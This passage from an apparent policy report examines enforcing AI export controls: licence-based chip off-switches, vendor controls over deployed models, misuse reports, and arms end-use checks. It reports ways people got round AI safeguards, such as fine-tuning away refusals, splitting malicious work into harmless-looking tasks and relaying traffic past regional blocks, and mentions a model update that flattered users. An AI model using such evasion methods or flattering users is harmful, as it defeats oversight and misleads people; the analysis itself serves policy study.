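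A smuggler can also hide a chip more easily than a machine the size of a bus. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler would choose to run the chip under these conditions.

Nvidia says its chips do not accept a remote shutdown command. "There is no kill switch," the company said in a statement that Wccftech reproduced from Reuters. Its GPU monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, does not add one. When Nvidia introduced the software, it said that the data was read-only and that the tool could not change a GPU's configuration or operation. Nvidia might therefore learn that a chip was in a forbidden country but, as TechSpot noted, have no technical means of deactivating it.

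The Thai news site Posttoday reported in the subheading of *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), published on 1 December, that Nvidia was preparing to develop a remote shutdown system, but the article itself describes only location tracking. Nvidia's announcement of the previous day, which made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds abroad, contains no plan for remote shutdown. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), published in Chinese the same day, is more accurate and warns against mistaking Fleet Intelligence for a remote-shutdown system. It also notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or whether it covers equipment already installed.

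Nvidia has a product that the press calls a kill switch, which may have added to the confusion. *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, September 2026) describes Sentry, a security platform that can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. Sentry isolates misbehaving software and is not a means of shutting down a smuggled chip.

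### Letting a licence expire on the chip

Since a smuggler can block a stop command, most proposals for chips make the chip work only while it has a current licence. The authority that issues licences can then stop the chip by not renewing its licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a simple version that a manufacturer could install through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that names one chip and grants it a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then goes through these steps:

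1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence with its own device number and a genuine signature.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence as used and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at around 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last just under a week of continuous work. Because the licence counts cycles, the chip doesn't need a reliable real-time clock, as it would if the licence had an expiry date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists such a clock among the requirements for rules that depend on time.

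Expiring licences work at disconnected sites, where a stop command fails. The owner could collect its chips' device numbers, email them to the regulator from another computer, and carry the licences back by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also allows for delivery on physical media. When a licence expires, the chip could drop to reduced capacity instead of stopping completely, an option in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). This might let a hospital keep essential services going while it sorted out a mistake.

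Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months. The chip must reject altered firmware, block the installation of older firmware versions and have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already meets these conditions, though Petrie could not tell how much of the protected memory was free.

A customer could still try to cheat by hoarding licences in case the regulator later refused to issue more, so Petrie suggests that the regulator demand signed proof that the chip has used its old ones. One faulty firmware release could also undo the scheme on chips that still accept that release. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency and then accidentally published a driver that removed the limit from one of them.

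The greatest weakness is that a well-equipped laboratory with physical access to the chip might tamper with the circuit that checks the licence. Petrie's 2025 paper therefore proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each one controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and checks its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5 percent of an H100. But manufacturers could add them only to new generations of chips, not to the millions already sold.

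This stronger design also makes accidents more disruptive. A block's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut a whole data centre would need new licences before it could resume work.

### How long should a licence last?

A short licence stops smuggled chips sooner, but it also gives the renewal system more chances to stop lawful ones by mistake. Suppose that 100,000 chips have licences lasting 90 days, and that a smuggler diverts one of them at a random moment. It may have anything from 0 to 90 days left, so on average it runs for another 45. Now suppose that renewal wrongly fails 0.1 percent of the time. With four renewals a year,

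wrongful stoppages = 100,000 × 0.001 × 4 = 400 a year.

With a licence of *L* days, a system runs for an average of *L* ÷ 2 days after diversion and needs 365 ÷ *L* renewals a year. Halving the licence period therefore halves the average running time after diversion but doubles the number of renewals.

| Licence length | Average running time after diversion | Wrongful stoppages a year |
|---|---|---|
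| 1 year | About 183 days | 100 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 400 |
| 30 days | 15 days | About 1,200 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | About 5,200 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 36,500 |

These figures are correct only if the authority learns of the diversion immediately, which is optimistic. Until it finds out, it will keep renewing the licence for anyone who appears to be the lawful owner. If discovery takes 60 days, a chip with a 90-day licence runs for an average of 105 days (60 before discovery, plus 45 left on the licence). A one-day licence reduces this only to 60.5 days, while wrongful stoppages rise about ninetyfold. Money spent on finding diverted chips faster would probably do more good than very short licences.

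Renewing ten days before expiry could prevent many of the mistakes by giving owners time to try again after a failure. If failures were independent, two in a row would happen once in a million renewals, or less than once a year across all 100,000 chips. However, early renewal would also mean that a diverted chip always had at least ten days left, so its average running time would rise from 45 days to 55.

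A second attempt doesn't help when both failures have the same cause, such as a wrong entry in the register of owners. If the licensing service went down, no chips would stop for ten days. After that, about 1,100 would stop every day if renewal dates were spread evenly. This could disrupt many more chips, because a large training run can stall when a few of its synchronized machines drop out.

### Flexible guarantees

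A licence controls only whether a chip runs. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would also enforce rules about what it runs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can block or encrypt it. The rules might limit the size of a training run or the number of chips that can work together.

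FlexHEG includes an off-switch because the secure processor would need a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner did not install one. In response to tampering, the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and blow microscopic fuses, permanently ruining the chip. A later version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), makes destroying the chip optional.

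An owner forced to install every update might fear that the rules would become steadily more restrictive. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues propose that each update require signatures from several authorised parties, and that owners always be able to return to a minimal set of rules that everyone had accepted in advance. These protections would also restrain the vendor. FlexHEG's designers intended it for international agreements in which no single company or country could change the rules alone. A vendor that wanted sole control over when to stop a customer's chips would therefore have to leave out much of what makes the design acceptable.

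The 2024 paper describes a project to build a prototype from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, without the full security of the design. It estimates that the remaining work would take several years and says it was still uncertain how much security could be achieved.

### The dispute over kill switches

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the policy case for off-switches. It argued that broad export bans hurt American chipmakers and alienate partner countries, and that smugglers get round them. If chips needed renewable operating licences, the government could permit more sales and act only against owners who broke the terms. The report noted that some commercial hardware already works this way. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the mechanism secure enough,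 and it proposed starting with firmware licences for exports to places with a high risk of diversion.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), Nvidia rejected built-in kill switches altogether, arguing that one would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It listed equipment that depends on its GPUs, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems. It also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means of government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and buyers avoided it.

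Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises the same worry about the safety of hospitals and critical infrastructure, and adds that older chips could keep their security flaws long after designers have fixed newer ones. This is a serious problem for the strongest designs, such as Petrie's security blocks. Their verification keys are built permanently into the circuit to stop attackers from replacing them, which also prevents the manufacturer from doing so. A firmware licence is easier to repair, but it is also more exposed to attack.

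Part of Nvidia's case concerns secret controls, and that part is weaker against a licence that the buyer knows about and accepts in the contract. CNAS also wants to limit licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips. This would exclude most scanners and games consoles, but hospitals and airports increasingly rely on data centres too.

The danger of a single point of failure is harder to dismiss, but its severity depends on the design. A hacker who stole the vendor's credentials could use a stop command to shut down lawful customers everywhere at once, whereas one who stole a licence-signing key could only keep chips running that ought to stop. To disable lawful chips under a licence system, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key, corrupt the register or block renewals until the licences ran out. Petrie's remedies include backups in different places, separate keys for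 different batches of chips, and licences that last long enough for operators to restore contact.

Petrie also suggests requiring more than one party to sign each licence. If any two of three parties could approve a licence, one stolen key would not be enough to forge it, and one lost key would not stop anybody's chips. Petrie would rather keep the manufacturer out of the signing because of its conflict of interest, as CSET would with location checks. CNAS would allow either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue the licences.

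Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders use a similar device, which can stop a car from starting if the borrower misses a payment. The New York Times reported in 2014 that lenders had fitted these devices to about two million cars. Some borrowers told the paper that the devices had stranded them in dangerous places, or had disabled their cars when they were only a few days behind. People evidently will buy machines that the seller can disable, at least when they have few other choices, but foreign governments that can buy from rival suppliers may be less willing.

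American law will probably not require kill switches soon, since the Chip Security Act would not mandate them, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses. Vendors could still add them.

A company selling a whole bundle could put the expiring licence on its model instead of the chips. Petrie and colleagues include a related option, in which the model's weights stay encrypted and work only on approved devices. The vendor could supply the decryption key for a limited period and decline to renew it. The customer would lose the vendor's model but could load an open-weight one onto the same chips. This would allow a hospital to recover from a mistaken cut-off, but it would also allow a customer that the vendor had good reason to stop to continue using AI.

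## Can the vendor make foreign customers follow safety rules?

A vendor that runs the model can enforce many of its rules directly, because every request passes through its systems and the vendor can refuse it. If the customer runs the model, the vendor must rely on the customer's contractual promise to follow most of those rules. Even on their own services, vendors often discover misuse late, and in one prominent case journalists discovered it first.

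### What survives when the customer runs the model

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sued the Pentagon in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in that case describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Filters check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that lists prohibited uses.

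A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can also check who its customers are, move them all to a new version, withdraw a faulty one, and report serious incidents to regulators. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later without users having to do anything. If customers had been running their own copies, each would have had to reinstall the older version, and some might have kept the update because they preferred it.

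The table shows how well these controls work under three arrangements that give the vendor less power. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on the customer's own examples. The entries assume the model has no expiring licence.

| Control | Vendor runs the model but keeps no data | Customer runs its own copy | Customer fine-tunes its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Work as usual | Cover the buyer, but not later users | Cover the buyer, but not later users |
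| Usage policy | Vendor can close the account, but has little evidence of past use | Contract only | Contract only |
| Refusals trained into the model | Remain | Remain, but the customer can look for ways round them unobserved | Customer can often remove them |
| Misuse filters | Check each request, but the vendor can't search old ones for patterns | Work only if the customer leaves them on | Work only if the customer leaves them on |
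| Forced updates | Work as usual | Customer decides | Customer decides, and may have to repeat the fine-tuning |
| Withdrawal of a faulty version | Works as usual | Vendor can only ask | Vendor can only ask |
| Incident reports | Vendor may be unable to reconstruct the incident | Depend on the customer | Depend on the customer |

The Pentagon's version of Claude, called Claude Gov, is close to the middle arrangement, although it reaches the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. It has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual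 limit".

Fine-tuning weakens even the protections inside the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. A vendor that hosts the fine-tuning can at least inspect the examples and test the result, but it can't do either when the customer holds the weights.

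Customers can have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have to ask about dangerous diseases, so Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. A foreign health ministry would need similar exceptions, and the vendor would have to decide whether to believe the ministry's description of its work.

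### What the threat reports show

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on misuse that they have detected and stopped. Anthropic analyzed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to study. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ten cases, including scams and covert influence campaigns from several countries.

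Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes the largest operation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. They were collecting Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's own models, a practice called distillation. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic can fairly claim to have detected the campaign, but detection did not stop it from averaging about 1.6 million exchanges a day over those three months.

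Filters worked better against narrow, well-defined dangers. A researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude was working on bird flu viruses that could spread among mammals. Anthropic's biological filters pushed the researcher onto its weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model.

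Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building surveillance tools, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the group split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. This seriously weakens a rule against surveillance, because most of the software in a surveillance system is ordinary databases and web pages.

Bans often didn't last. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Its investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions. The platform routed its traffic through the United States to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions, and hid its content by using a service that kept no data. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator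 was back within days, and later used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude might refuse.

Identity checks can also fail when the customer is genuine. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. The keys belonged to legitimate customers, so the hacker's requests were mixed in with theirs. A foreign telecoms company that resold an exported AI service would have many such keys to protect.

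None of these figures shows how much misuse the vendors missed. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. A rise in bans could mean that there is more misuse or that detection has improved. Anthropic (2025) called its measures "generally effective", but to measure how effective they are, a vendor would have to know how many offenders there were. A vendor could estimate its detection rate by paying outsiders to misuse the service secretly. If they opened 100 accounts and the vendor caught 60, its detection rate for that kind of misuse would be 60%, although real offenders might be more careful.

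Each vendor also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that offenders may use different AI models for different stages of their work. The October 2025 edition describes a probable Russian influence campaign that returned after earlier enforcement and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share what they find, but neither can close an account on the other's service.

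### Microsoft and the Israeli military

State customers are a harder test of enforcement than anonymous offenders, because the vendor often wants to keep their business. In May 2025, after employees and the press raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other companies, and its reviews did not cover those systems.

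On 6 August the Guardian reported, after an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company opened a new review. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

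Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He said the company never looked at the ministry's content, but searched its own business records, including financial statements and emails, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't obtain under its privacy commitments.

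Microsoft enforced its rule against a government it had good commercial reasons to please. But its first review missed the problem, even though the data was stored on Microsoft's own cloud, and its second began with precise allegations from outside. Enforcement also came seven weeks after the article was published. Microsoft could stop providing the service, but it could not make the unit stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment.

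### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

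Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). He also said that a human makes the final decision.

Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, so one would expect it not to know how the Pentagon used Claude. Its policy for Pentagon work prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" but not all military use, so a human choosing targets with Claude's help would probably not have broken it. To check whether a human had really made the decision, Anthropic would have needed records from Palantir or the Pentagon. A vendor with a usage policy can therefore have its reputation at stake without being able to find out whether the customer complied.

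### The Pentagon's case against vendor control

By the time of the strike, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open dispute. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

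In the Pentagon's memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected to what he called an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for exceptions to its restrictions. A commander would have reason to dislike that arrangement, whether or not it is what Anthropic proposed.

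The designation rested on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under one of them, a procurement law that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The court found that Anthropic had no back door into deployed models and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

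On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. This designation came under a 2018 supply-chain law covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever.

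Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, so a company that openly enforces its contract would not be a supply-chain risk. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the same designation.

Any customer that wants the latest model depends on the vendor for it, even if the vendor has no access to the customer's machines. The vendor can train new refusals into that model, but it can't use them to stop a particular operation right away.

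Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, so the panel's ruling remains in force for now. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

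### Whose rules?

An exported system may be subject to the exporting country's law, the importing country's law and the vendor's own policy. When these differ, the vendor can often follow the strictest, because a company may usually refuse business that the law allows. Microsoft did this when it applied its surveillance rule to the Israeli unit.

The approach fails when a government orders the vendor to provide a service. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an American law that can compel companies to supply the government, to get Claude without restrictions. An importing country could make a similar demand of a data centre on its territory. If two governments give conflicting orders, the vendor will probably obey the one that can hurt it more. For an American company that is usually the US government, so foreign customers would be following American policy presented as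 safety rules.

"All lawful uses" would be an especially weak standard abroad, because a government that wants to monitor its critics can often legalize the monitoring. But the vendor's policy can sometimes help uphold a country's law against one of its own agencies. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, and the consultant had designed the platform to avoid that requirement.

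Vendors don't apply the same rules to every government. By January 2026, the policy for Anthropic's Pentagon partners allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, which the commercial policy restricted more tightly. Such exceptions may be sensible for a customer the vendor trusts, but a foreign ministry that can't get them will reasonably doubt that the rules are only about safety.

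### The EU's division of duties

An importing country can also write the safety rules itself. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. It divides responsibility between "providers", which develop a model or system and put it on the market, and "deployers", which use an AI system in their work.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025.

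Deployers have duties mainly when they use "high-risk" systems, in areas such as hiring or policing. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, they must tell the provider and the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028.

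This division suits the bundle in one respect, because the customer has a legal duty to report problems that the vendor can't see. It doesn't require the vendor to supervise everything customers do. It also leaves a gap for fine-tuning. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a customer who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a customer who does so generally wouldn't become the provider. The customer could still become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what the model is for, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exemption would cover much of what the Israeli unit and the Pentagon were doing.

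### Can customers simply use open-weight models?

A customer that dislikes the vendor's rules can download an open-weight model and run it without a vendor. For example, Claude helped write the software for the Malian platform, but the finished system, which covers about 25 million SIM cards, runs on local models in Mali. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban had no effect on the platform.

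Many people bought access to Claude through resellers, invented identities and replaced thousands of banned accounts. The bird flu researcher kept using Anthropic's weakest models for weeks. Convenience may explain some of this, but the effort suggests that the best closed models still had an advantage over open-weight models for some purposes. A vendor can use that advantage to make customers accept rules, at least for difficult work such as engineering and research.

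Distillation reduces the vendor's advantage. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen models, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. A vendor that fails to enforce its rule against distillation therefore helps create an alternative that customers can use to avoid all its other rules.

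The vendor's rules matter least for routine work that an older model can do well enough, such as summarising intercepted phone calls. A security service needs to set up a system for this only once.

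## How well have end-use checks on exported arms worked?

The United States has monitored exported weapons for decades. In peacetime, its checks establish fairly well whether a buyer still has the weapons, but they reveal little about how the buyer uses them. Auditors have found that the government often does little when it learns of a possible violation.

The US government runs three sets of end-use checks. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell abroad under licence. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the government itself sells or donates. BIS checks civilian goods with military uses, including AI chips.

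### Blue Lantern

The State Department set up its Blue Lantern programme in 1990 to investigate suspicious licence applications and reports of diversion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*. Every licensed arms export is subject to the programme under the department's *End-use monitoring* rule, but the department checks only a few hundred cases a year. Embassy staff do the checks, sometimes with officials from the department's licensing office, according to Export Law Blog's *Beware My Power, Blue Lantern's Light!* (2007).

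State chooses which cases to check partly by using a watch list of about 295,000 names. If an application mentions one of them, officials review the match and may order a check. The check can take place before State grants the licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. Before shipment, officials try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods and can store them safely. After delivery, they check whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as agreed.

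The latest figures are in *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the US State Department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 and rated 27% of those "unfavourable".

The State Department Office of Inspector General has explained that an unfavourable result can reflect derogatory, incomplete or inaccurate information in the licence application, so it does not necessarily mean that anyone diverted weapons. The most common reason in 2025 was that someone refused to cooperate (55 cases). In another 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a foreign company existed.

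The State Department can respond by denying the application, removing a company from a licence, adding names to the watch list or referring the case to its compliance office. Most of these measures work best before shipment. If a buyer refuses to let inspectors in after delivery, the department can block its future purchases but has no direct way to recover the weapons.

### What the failure rate means

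Suppose that State grants 20,000 licences in a year and checks 300 of them, and that 90 of the checks are unfavourable. The checks cover

300 ÷ 20,000 = 1.5% of licences,

and 30% of them fail. It would be wrong to conclude that 30% of all licences, or 6,000, were bad, because State aims its checks at suspicious cases.

State can infer little from the 30%. Suppose that 1,000 of the licences looked suspicious and that the 300 checks were typical of that group. About 30% of the 1,000, or 300 licences, would then be bad. State would still know nothing about the other 19,000, and the total number of bad licences depends heavily on them.

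| Share of unsuspicious licences that are bad | Bad licences in total | Share of all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 319 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 490 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1,250 | 6.3% |

All three rows are consistent with the same 90 failures. The figure for diversion would be smaller still, since many bad licences involve only poor paperwork or an uncooperative buyer. For 2024, when 123 of 341 closed checks were unfavourable, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* listed only four cases of unauthorised re-export or retransfer.

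Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The unfavourable share fell from more than 40% in 2019 to 36% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, which the law firm took as a sign of better compliance. But State began about a third more checks in 2025 than in 2024, and may have included less suspicious cases. Refusals to cooperate also rose, from 32 in 2024 to 55 in 2025. Regional figures are even less reliable because they are based on so few checks. In South and Central Asia, the unfavourable share rose from 17% to 50%, but State began only about six checks there in 2024 and about 16 in 2025.

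A random sample would give a better estimate of the failure rate. If State picked 300 licences at random and three failed, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 3%. Random checks would catch fewer offenders, so State might choose only some of its checks this way. The estimate would still cover only the kinds of failure that an inspector can detect.

### Golden Sentry

A foreign government that buys weapons from the US government must agree to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure, ask permission before passing them on, and let American officials observe how it uses them. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages Golden Sentry, the programme for checking whether buyers keep these promises, and sets out the rules in the *End Use Monitoring* chapter of its manual.

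American military staff at embassies do most of the inspections. For ordinary equipment they must make at least one routine observation every quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, describes inspectors watching mechanics service American helicopters. On another visit, an official noticed markings on some vehicles suggesting that the buyer had given the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

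An enhanced tier covers weapons that would do serious damage in the wrong hands. They may contain secret technology or built-in encryption, or be small enough for terrorists to carry and hide. Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices are all in this tier. The normal procedure has five steps:

1. American specialists certify the building where the buyer will store the weapons. Night-vision devices are exempt from this step.
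2. The military service supplying the weapons sends their serial numbers to a central database.
3. Within 90 days of delivery, inspectors count every item by serial number.
4. They repeat the count every year and inspect the security of the building.
5. The buyer reports any item that it fires, loses or destroys.

Inspectors can put a tamper-evident seal or lock on a container and, the following year, check that it is intact instead of opening the container. If the seal or lock is broken, they must open the container to confirm the serial number, as the U.S. Army's *End use monitoring is the key to success in foreign military sales* explains.

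DSCA also sends its own teams to assess how well the embassy and the buyer are doing. It chooses the weapons for inspection about 90 days ahead, and the embassy tells the buyer that the team is coming. Rehman's objection to announced audits of AI chips applies here too, although a buyer would find it harder to replace a missing missile with a convincing substitute that has the right serial number than to fix or hide other problems before the team arrives.

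DSCA and the embassy must report suspected violations to the State Department, which investigates and decides what to do. If the President or Congress finds that a country has substantially broken its agreement, US law bans further transfers, with some exceptions. The ban lasts until the President determines that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not recur.

### BIS checks

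The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects dual-use goods mainly after they have left the United States. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, 54 before BIS granted a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Officers visit the buyer and try to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as it said it would. The report gives no failure rate for these visits.

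BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. The number of checks was about 6% of that figure. This is not the share of exports that BIS inspects, because one licence can cover several shipments and BIS can also check goods that needed no licence.

Export control officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. BIS had roughly a dozen of these officers in 2024, so each would have done about 135 checks that year, or between two and three a week, often in several countries. BIS says it has greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026. The bureau as a whole had grown gradually before then, from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which also found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. In a February 2025 report on firearms exports, GAO also urged the Commerce Department to address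 staffing gaps and potentially conflicting duties in its end-use monitoring.

Inspectors need the host country's permission. In China, BIS has to arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce, which for years allowed few of them. Since October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start to move the company to the Entity List, which generally means suppliers need a licence.

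The deadline seems to have helped. In August 2023 BIS removed 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after it was able to check them. A seller can therefore get its inspectors in, even to a country that doesn't want them, if the buyer still needs something it sells.

### Counting weapons in Ukraine and Israel

The war in Ukraine was Golden Sentry's hardest test. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) examined the enhanced-tier weapons that the United States and its partners had sent to Ukraine. By 2 June 2023 these were worth about $1.7 billion, and inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of them, or 59%.

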